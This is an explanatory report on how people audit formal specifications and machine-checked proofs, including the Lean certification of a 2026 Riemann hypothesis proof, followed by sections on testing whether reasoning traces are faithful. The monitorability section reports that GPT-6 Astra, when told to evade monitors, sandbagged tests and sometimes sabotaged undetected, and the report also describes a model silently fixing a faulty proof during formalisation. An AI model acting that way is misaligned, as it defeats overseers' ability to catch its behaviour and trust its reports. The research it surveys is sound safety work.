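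Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Participants saw a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and a rule that limited how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose among three answers: the rule guaranteed a win, no plan could satisfy the rule, or some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each person judged 30 rules and earned money for each correct answer.

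The rules appeared in three formats: the raw formula, indented English text, and a decision tree with the conditions as nodes.

On average, participants judged 45% of the rules correctly, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a rule guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%.

People were usually right when the rule guaranteed a win for blue, but usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found a single winning plan. For an auditor, accepting a rule that permits failure is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one.

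Neither the format nor the complexity of the rule made a significant difference. People tended to prefer the English text, but there was no evidence that they judged rules better with it. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. A more likely explanation is that all three formats showed the rule's conditions, while the question was about the plans the rule permits, which readers had to work out for themselves.

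People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the 13 participants in the familiar group were very confident and no less so when they were wrong, while the others were slightly less confident in their wrong answers. Experts' confidence would therefore be of little help to an organisation deciding which of their judgements to double-check. Siu and colleagues point out that formal training rarely includes this kind of manual checking, and suggest that experience in auditing or quality assurance might help more.

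### Drawing examples before answering

A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also called *STL* for short, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Fifty-five adults completed the experiment, each judging ten rules in a simpler game with one blue player. This time they could answer only that a rule guaranteed a win or that it didn't.

One group only judged the rules. A second group had to draw paths on the grid before answering. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a rule to approve it, or one losing path that obeyed it to reject it. A third group did the same with feedback from software, which did not accept any path that broke the rule.

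| Group | Rules judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths took people about twice as long and did not reliably improve their accuracy. Guessing would have scored 50% here, so scores above the first study's 45% don't necessarily mean that people did better. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. With about 14 people left in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 16 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from drawing paths.

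The feedback did make the task less frustrating. Eight people who drew paths without feedback said they were confused, compared with one who had it. People without feedback also made more basic mistakes than they realised, since 34% of the paths they submitted broke the rule.

The instructions may have encouraged the wrong kind of search. A rule is unsafe if even one path that obeys it loses, so three winning paths don't prove that it is safe. When people wrongly approved an unsafe rule, the paths they drew usually obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to produce valid examples, but chose winning ones.

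One participant searched in the opposite direction by imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate them. For the clinic's fridge rule, software might show a fridge at −5 °C for ten hours, and a nurse who couldn't read the formula would see the problem at once.

### Misreading what the symbols mean

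Some readers go wrong earlier because they misunderstand the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a related notation for sequences of states. Two of the researchers had attended a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice.

In one survey on linear temporal logic (LTL), 57 students gave wrong English explanations for 23% of the formulas and made mistakes in 47% of the formulas they wrote themselves. Among 29 researchers who had already encountered LTL, the error rates were 15% for explaining and 28% for writing. Auditors mostly read formulas, which is the easier task, but even the researchers misread about one in seven.

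The word "until" caused particular trouble. In LTL, `x until y` means that `y` eventually happens and that `x` holds up to that point. About half the students in that survey thought that `y` might never happen. Others thought that `x` had to stop once `y` began.

English encourages the second mistake. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two sentences about a robot. If we read that its motor is on until it reaches its destination, we assume the motor then stops, but if we read that it won't leave the dock until its battery is full, we don't assume it leaves at that moment. The formula never requires `x` to stop. If the clinic has a rule that the generator runs until mains power returns, a reader may wrongly think the rule also prevents the generator from burning fuel afterwards. Translating the formula into English could make this mistake more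 likely, because "until" is ambiguous and the symbol isn't.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed some of the 2022 data and found signs of the bias towards approval they had seen in their own experiment. People had more trouble recognising that a sequence broke a formula than that it fitted one.

A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, collected more than 3,000 answers in five surveys. The table gives the share of wrong answers in four of them.

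| Who took the survey | Does this sequence fit the formula? | Explain the formula in English | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same course after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| Students on a specialist course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |

Comparisons between rows are unreliable, partly because the surveys used different sets of questions and the researchers had no lecture or homework to prepare them. But within every row, people did best when they only had to judge one concrete sequence.

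Siu and colleagues also describe older research by Vinter and colleagues on Z, a notation for specifying software. It found that trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday reasoning habits. The computer scientists treated a case as relevant because it mentioned the same things as the rule, even where the rule didn't apply. When a specification referred to real objects, they reasoned from what they knew about those objects. Someone who knows how vaccine fridges should work might likewise read a minimum temperature into the clinic's rule.

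In another Z study, by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% for logical implications and 63% for operations that the specification left incomplete. Knowing the symbols therefore poorly predicts how well someone will notice what a specification leaves out.

### Asking people about examples instead of formulas

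Language models can now write temporal-logic formulas from ordinary requirements, so people who never learned the notation may have to approve them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to help by having the model explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents. It also considers software that draws a formula as a timeline. But a model that misunderstood the requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation.

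Prasad and colleagues' system, PICK, lets people choose between formulas without seeing them. A language model proposes several formulas for the same requirement, and software adds variants that contain common misreadings. The software then looks for sequences that satisfy one candidate but not another. A person says whether each sequence is acceptable, and the system drops candidates that conflict with the answers.

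One of their requirements is that a red light comes on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A model might produce a formula that accepts only sequences in which the light is on at the start. To expose the mistake, the system can show a sequence in which the light comes on second and ask whether it is allowed. Participants who knew almost nothing about LTL worked through a median of 8 to 13 sequences, depending on how many candidate formulas there were. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a person labels sequences and answers questions in plain language.

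These methods use the task that people did best in the surveys. But they can only expose a mistake if the candidates differ on it. If every candidate for the clinic's fridge rule lacks a lower limit, none of the system's questions will target freezing. A person might still notice the problem if a sequence happened to include a frozen fridge.

### Proofs as trees and as text

Examples help people test a specification, but to find which step of a proof is wrong, an auditor has to follow the proof itself. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies of how people understand proofs, three of which compared trees with text.

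The proofs used description logic, a formal language for stating how categories relate to each other. Some large medical vocabularies are built on it. A mistake in such a vocabulary can imply, for example, that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand. A proof shows which statements led to that conclusion.

In the first study, 16 students with some training in logic each read a long text, a short text, a long tree and a short tree. The short versions left out or merged easy steps. Students rated short proofs as easier in both formats. When they ranked all four, short trees had the best median rank and long texts the worst. An auditor might prefer the long versions, because there can be an error in a step that the writer considered too easy to include.

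A larger study tested how well 173 people recruited online understood proofs shown as trees or text. The proofs described imaginary things such as "woals" and "luxis", so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each person read two trees and two texts, one of each interactive. The questions included which statement could correctly replace a step in the proof and which parts of a summary were wrong. People ranked trees as easier to understand than text, but answered the questions no better with them.

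This is weak evidence that the formats are equally good, because the test was far too hard. People averaged 2.4 points out of 12, which left little room for one format to do worse than another. In the last study, 108 people read easier proofs, and each person saw only one format. They averaged 2.3 out of 6, and again neither format had a clear advantage.

*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a newer study in the same line of research, had the opposite problem, because its test was too easy to show whether either of two kinds of explanation helped. The study gave 63 computer science students small sets of rules and asked which statements followed from them. Before each task, one group saw a counterexample, a situation in which the rules hold but a statement is false. Another group saw an extra rule that would make the statement follow, and a third saw no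 explanation. All three groups averaged about 21 out of 24.

Another of their experiments bears on whether interfaces should collapse parts of a proof. Ninety-five people each studied two proofs by opening a tree one step at a time. Before one of the proofs, they watched a video explaining the background to about half its steps. They could have skipped those steps, but they opened about as many steps, took about as long and found the proof about as difficult as they did without a video.

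In interviews with seven people who knew some logic, some said they had opened the whole proof because they doubted what the video had told them. Such doubt is useful in an auditor, but it means that folding may save less work than designers hope. The interviews also showed that people could pass the comprehension test without opening the proof, by following the wording of the questions. The number of steps someone opened was therefore a poor measure of how much checking they did.

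None of these studies asked people to find a planted error in a proof.

### When a tree should save memory

Whether a tree helps readers may depend on the shape of the proof. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called cutwidth, which reflects how many intermediate claims a reader has to keep in mind when reading a proof from top to bottom. If the claims are written out in a given order, the width of that order is the largest number of links that cross any line drawn between two neighbouring claims. The cutwidth is the smallest width that any valid order can achieve.

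Suppose the corrected version of the clinic's calculation gives the tank size and the reserve, then the 40 litres available, the burn rate, the 8 hours of running time, the length of the power cut and finally the conclusion. At most two links cross any line, so the reader never has to hold more than two claims at once. If the same argument were written with all four starting figures first, as in many technical documents, the width would rise to four.

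A tree should therefore help least when the text is in a good order and the cutwidth is low. Alrabbaa and colleagues used cutwidth to compare proofs and did not test readers. An experiment could vary cutwidth while keeping the number of steps fixed, to separate the effect of memory from the effect of length.

### Explorable proofs

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps the written proof and links it to a formal version. A language model translates the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The software then uses the Lean version to work out examples and find which claims depend on which.

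One theorem shown in the interface is that if a whole number *x* is greater than 2, then *x*² − 1 is not prime, because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). A reader can set *x* to 5 and see each step worked out with that value, ending at 24. If the reader sets *x* to 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the interface marks the statements that no longer hold. Clicking on a claim shows the earlier steps it relies on and the later steps that use it.

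Sixteen computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with this interface and another pair with an ordinary written proof and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory.

| | Explorable proof | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness of answers (0–3) | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Scrambled steps put in the right position | 59% | 64% |
| Examples viewed, or questions put to the chatbot | 10.8 | 2.8 |

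The difference in correctness was statistically significant. An instructor who didn't know which tool students had used compared their descriptions of the proofs and preferred those written with explorable proofs in 78% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. Some of that preference may reflect style, because the instructor valued precise notation and the interface had shown students the formulas worked out in full.

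Students were no better at putting the steps in order, so the gain probably didn't come from a better memory of the proof's sequence. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that the gain came partly from how quickly students could try new examples. Students rated the worked examples as more useful than the links between steps, although 10 of the 12 students with recorded sessions used those links at least once.

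Kambhamettu and colleagues describe e-Proofs, an earlier set of videos by Alcock and Wilkinson that used visual annotations to show mathematics students how statements in a proof connect to their premises. Students liked the videos, but their measured comprehension did not improve. Explorable proofs may have done better because they let students try their own examples, which the videos did not, but the two studies also used different comparisons.

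The explorable-proofs study used only correct proofs, so it did not test whether the interface helps people find errors. In the one proof that Kambhamettu and colleagues examined in detail, the software correctly recovered 19 of 22 dependencies. A reader who relied on the interface's links to trace an error could miss the other three.

The Lean proof may also use a different method from the written one. For the theorem that *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8 whenever *n* is odd, the written proof factorised the expression, while the generated Lean proof replaced *n* with 2*k* + 1. When the methods differ, a valid Lean proof shows that the theorem is true but not that the written steps are right. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that the formal backing could give mistakes in the interface "unwarranted credibility", and recommend that readers still check the mathematics themselves.

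## Machine-checked reasoning in practice: what people still have to check

When a proof checker accepts a formal proof, nobody has to search the proof for a faulty step. People still have to check that the theorem says what they meant, that its definitions and assumptions are right, and that the checker itself works. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much machine checking can reduce what people have to audit. The proof is 17 million lines long, but the statements it proves take up only about twenty lines.

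### What a proof checker settles

In Lean, the language behind the explorable proofs, a theorem consists of a statement and its proof. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's basic rules, regardless of who wrote it or how well it is organised. A human auditor who can only spot-check a long deduction can't guarantee that every step is valid.

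A proof can still depend on something that nobody has proved. Authors can add their own axioms, which Lean takes as given, or write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the blue ticks beside a finished theorem appear even when the theorem uses an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. An auditor can find such gaps by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on and checking that only the three standard ones appear.

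The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version about all "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement without an error.

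People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) planted such a mistake in a version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version tests whether a difference is zero, using subtraction that stops at zero instead of going negative. Because 6 − 20 then counts as 0, the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six proof checkers accepted the proof. He tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gives the right total for only one of them.

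### How people certified the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certification answers four questions from the Xena Project's post:

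| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the definition in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem |
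| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

The exported proof is plain data, so any malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not interfere with the checkers.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo, confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran every file through Lean's kernel again. He also used nanoda, a checker that another developer wrote independently in a different programming language. It checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the proof depends on and found no errors.

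Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran similar checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), he reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes on a large machine and a newer checker, con-leche, took just over three. The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself, while Rubinstein and Sutherland also checked four related theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

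Both men used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company whose model had found the proof, to run their checks. The agent only ran the checkers, which are ordinary programs, so the verdict does not depend on Claude's judgement. If it did, that connection would be a serious weakness. Rubinstein published his scripts and Sutherland published the exported proof, so anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the work without Claude.

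### Reading the twenty lines

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. In words, it says:

```
for every complex number s,
  if zeta(s) = 0
  and s is none of the even numbers -2, -4, -6, ...
  and s differs from 1
  then s has real part 1/2
```

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the proof, tests the statement by removing one condition at a time. Without the condition on even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero whose real part isn't 1/2.

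The condition that *s* is not 1 was missing when David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. If that value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been trivially false. The value is actually about −0.977, so the condition changes nothing. But a reader who knew the mathematics and not Lean's conventions would have had no reason to worry about the value at 1.

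The twenty lines also use terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere, including the zeta function, so a reader has to trust those definitions or check them too. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already published work on the definitions and the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the proof. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with Alpöge's release, so they needed a separate check. In two of them, replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would include actual zeros and make the statement false.

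The checkers established that the theorem is true, but not why. Rubinstein began writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to 13 assumptions, none of which it fully proved. Three days later, a group at Anthropic released a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

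Once a machine has checked the steps, a reasoning graph helps people follow the argument rather than check each step. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, links them to the Lean source and marks which parts a checker has tested separately. A wrong link in this graph could confuse a reader, but it would not cast doubt on the theorem.

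### Checking the checker

Lean's kernel has accepted a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. A week-old copy of nanoda, a separate checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, already fixed in the latest version. De Moura still recommends using a second checker, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program. People have to keep both checkers up to date, however.

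Joachim Breitner developed the checker con-leche in response to such bugs. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote most of the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is somewhat circular, because it relies on the old checker to verify the new one. For a false theorem to be accepted, a bug in the official kernel would have to conceal a bug in con-leche, and nanoda would also have to miss the error.

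Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The Lean Language Reference nevertheless classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends comparing them with a trusted copy of the statement, as the communities did for the Riemann proof.

People also have to interpret what the checkers report. The copies of con-leche that came with Lean declined to process the Riemann proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A newer version accepted the proof. Someone who read "declined" as "rejected" would have raised a false alarm.

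### When the statement is itself thousands of lines long

Few theorems have a statement as short as the Riemann hypothesis. The Xena Project describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

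The post calls the proof itself the strongest evidence that this statement is right. The proof does help rule out some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition admitted groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and could still be proved.

AI now produces formal proofs much faster than people can read long statements. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that people worked for about 20 years on the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. AI wrote Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation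 but warn that rushing it could do lasting damage.

A correct formal theorem may not be the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 results that came with code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

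In a smaller audit, Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages and found a similar gap. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Neither audit's count measures how often AI mistranslates a statement, since some of OpenAI's code was probably just unfinished and the other audit covered a single website. Both do show that saying "a machine checked it" can mislead readers about the accompanying sentence even when it is true of the code.

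Sometimes the formal statement should differ from the original wording. Erdős problem 123 asks about sums of numbers built from three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, each at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. If all three are 1, the only number available is 1, so the answer is trivially no. The Lean version on Colin Snyder's website Star Fleet Math requires all three to be greater than 1, and is labeled there as the intended statement. An auditor who compared only the wording would see a narrower claim and might suspect the author of making the problem easier. To judge the change, the auditor has to know what Erdős meant to ask.

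### A valid proof of a different argument

A formal proof can also hide an error in the reasoning being audited. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty written proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0. The correct factorisation is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model corrected the error without saying so, and Lean accepted the result.

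The same thing could happen to the clinic's calculation. In the version with a seven-hour power cut, the first model gets the right answer even though it divides the wrong amount of fuel. A second model asked to formalise the paragraph might use the 40 litres that are available, prove that 8 hours is more than 7, and pass every check. The clinic would learn that the vaccines are safe but not that the first model had ignored the reserve, and might trust that model when a power cut lasts ten hours.

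Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One step in the paper limits how sharply the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary, given the smoothness of its input. The paper's bound requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output, whereas the corresponding Lean result requires five. Another step has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't claim that the paper's own argument is wrong, but they point out that the Lean proof doesn't show that this argument is correct.

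This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. But someone auditing the written reasoning would have to compare each written step with its formal version, and so would still do much of the reading that the checker was supposed to save them.

### Turning ordinary policies into logic

Some companies apply the same division of labour to everyday rules. Amazon announced a tool called Automated Reasoning checks in 2024. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules, the customer reviews and tests them, and software then checks a chatbot's answers against the approved rules.

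Suppose the clinic's policy says that staff must discard vaccines that have been too warm for too long, unless a pharmacist has approved them. A model might translate this as:

```
discard if hours_above_8C > 2 and not pharmacist_approved
```

The model guessed the two-hour limit in the rule, since the policy never mentioned two hours. The rule also doesn't settle whether three separate hours on different nights exceed the limit, or whether the pharmacist has to approve each batch. Once a manager has approved the rule, software can prove that a vaccine kept at 9 °C for 90 minutes is acceptable, but that conclusion is reliable only if the model guessed the limit correctly.

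The longer a policy is, the more likely it is to contain such a mistake. If a model had a 98% chance of translating each rule correctly, and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 30% chance of translating a 60-rule policy without a mistake. The manager may not catch the mistakes, since people in the temporal-logic experiments often approved rules that allowed the outcome they were meant to prevent, even when the rules were written in English.

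Concrete cases should help more. An interface could ask the manager what to do with a batch that was too warm for one hour on each of three nights. The answer would show whether the rule should add the hours together.

Even after the rules are approved, the system can still get the facts wrong. If a nurse reports that the fridge "was off for most of the night", the system has to turn those words into a number of hours above 8 °C. It has to do this kind of translation for every new question, usually with no manager to review it.

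### What can and can't become a formal proof

Formalisation works best where people already agree on what the terms mean and can record the relevant facts. This is true of most mathematics, many questions about software, and rules such as filing deadlines, tax thresholds, dosage limits and who may open a file. Even in these cases, someone has to check that the recorded facts are right.

Many legal standards don't specify exactly what someone must do to meet them. A court deciding whether a clinic took reasonable care has to weigh the risks, the cost of precautions and what similar clinics do. A programmer could define reasonable care as checking the fridge every four hours, but a proof would then show only that the clinic met the programmer's standard. The programmer would have decided that four hours was reasonable before the proof began.

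Strategic decisions have a similar problem with predictions. Whether the clinic should buy a second generator depends on how often the power will fail, what fuel will cost and whether the supplier will deliver in an emergency. Given the prices, software can prove that the purchase pays for itself if there are at least five power cuts a year, but it can't prove that there will be five or decide how much money a spoiled batch of vaccines is worth to the patients who needed them.

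Bastounis and colleagues argue for a more general limit. A faithful translation of mathematical text has to resolve its ambiguities, and they say this is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Their result concerns a method that would work for every possible text. People can still settle a particular ambiguity by deciding what they mean, as Snyder did with the Erdős problem.

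A proof checker can still help with an argument that mixes calculation and judgement. In the clinic's original problem, the checker can confirm that 40 litres of fuel at 5 litres an hour last 8 hours, and that 8 hours is too short for a ten-hour power cut. Staff can then spend their time checking whether the generator burns 5 litres an hour with the fridge running, and whether the ten-hour forecast is reliable.

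## Whether structured traces are truer to how the model reached its answer

Structure makes a trace more faithful mainly when the answer has to come from the trace, as when a solver computes the answer from a program. If the model writes a checklist or graph and then writes the answer itself, it often fails to update the answer when someone changes the structure. A sound structure also doesn't show how a model reached its answer, because a second model can turn the first model's flawed argument into a valid Lean proof. A graph that another model draws from finished text can show which claims support which, but not what influenced the model that wrote the text.

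### How researchers test faithfulness

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint. In the clinic generator example, the hint could be the manager's remark that she is sure the fridge will be fine. If the remark changes the answer to "yes" but the trace includes only litres and hours, the trace fails the test.

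*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without stating the hint. Suppose the manager's remark leads the model to look again at the forecast, and it finds a good reason there to say "yes". The trace would contain the reasoning that produced the answer but not the remark that prompted it. This defence is fair, but the trace would still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the manager can sway the model.

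In an editing test, researchers cut the trace short, remove a step or insert a mistake, then have the model continue from there. If someone changes the clinic's 40 available litres to 30, the running time should fall from 8 hours to 6. If it stays at 8, the model probably didn't use that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives two reasons for caution: a model that reaches its answer by two routes will keep the answer when it loses one, and a model may fill in a missing step. A model that corrects a planted mistake will also keep its answer, even though it has clearly used the trace.

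Resampling measures how far each step moved the model towards its answer. Researchers stop the trace just before a step, let the model finish it many times and record the share of runs that reach the original answer. They repeat this from just after the step and compare the two shares. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations from each point. In their example, two re-checks read almost alike, but one made no difference and the other raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

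This takes a lot of computing, since a 300-step trace needs about 15,000 continuations. The results are also noisy. With 50 continuations per step, a measured share of 50% could be off by about 14 points either way. Du and colleagues therefore look for shifts that last over several steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it moved the share by more than 10 points.

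A step with no measured influence may still have been necessary. If a model nearly always subtracts the clinic's 20-litre reserve, stopping it just before the subtraction changes little, because the new continuations subtract the reserve too. The same problem affects one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. When they switched on longer reasoning in a small Qwen model, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began writing. But the continuations from the start also contained full traces, so the model may still have needed the trace even when the outcome was predictable.

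*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches each test to a way traces can mislead. Hint tests can expose reasons that a model made up for an answer it already had. Editing tests can expose text that gives the model room to compute without recording the computation. Researchers look for information hidden in the choice of words by paraphrasing the trace and checking whether the model does worse. A trace that passes one of these tests can easily fail another.

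Outsiders can rarely run editing or resampling tests on the leading closed models, because these tests require the raw trace and a way to restart the model from any point in it. Closed models usually return only summaries of their reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. Most of the evidence on structured traces therefore comes from smaller, open models.

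### What the tests show about prose

Prose traces often leave out things that changed the answer. Researchers showed this for ordinary language models in 2023, and Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed it for models trained to reason at length. Du and colleagues summarise this work as finding that models frequently based their answers on a hint without mentioning it.

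Du and colleagues used resampling to test how a hint affects the rest of a model's reasoning. They gave a small Qwen model 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a hint that the writer was not. Without the hint, the model sided with the writer 37% of the time, and 58% of its responses contained at least one step that made a measurable difference to the verdict. With the hint, it sided with the writer 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step.

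Prose can still reveal misbehaviour. Researchers call a trace monitorable if a person or another model can use it to catch harmful behaviour. In the title of a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues call monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence, because faithfulness depends on how the trace relates to the model's computation, and monitorability on what a reader can learn from the trace. The two are related, though. Du and colleagues cite research by Emmons and colleagues suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. For example, a model that can't carry out a long plan internally has to write some of it down.

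That protection appears to be weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. They also report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its traces remain legible and informative.

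These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, rather than how it behaves by default. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in Astra's traces, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the monitor that raised those flags read the traces, some of the difference could be because Astra's traces reveal less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

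The trend isn't uniform. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models. The developers use different tests, so their results don't show whether prose reasoning in general is becoming more or less faithful.

### Subquestions answered in isolation

If a hint can sway a model's whole trace, one remedy is to keep the hint out of most of the reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into subquestions and answer each one in a fresh context that left out the original question. The model inserted these answers into later subquestions and, once it had enough information, used the collected answers to answer the original question.

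In the clinic example, one subquestion might be how much fuel is available from a 60-litre tank with 20 litres in reserve. The model would answer this without seeing the manager's remark, but it would see the whole question again at the end, so the remark could still affect how it used the subanswers.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary prose and with subquestions answered one after another in a single context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and an early Claude-era model.

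| | Prose | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
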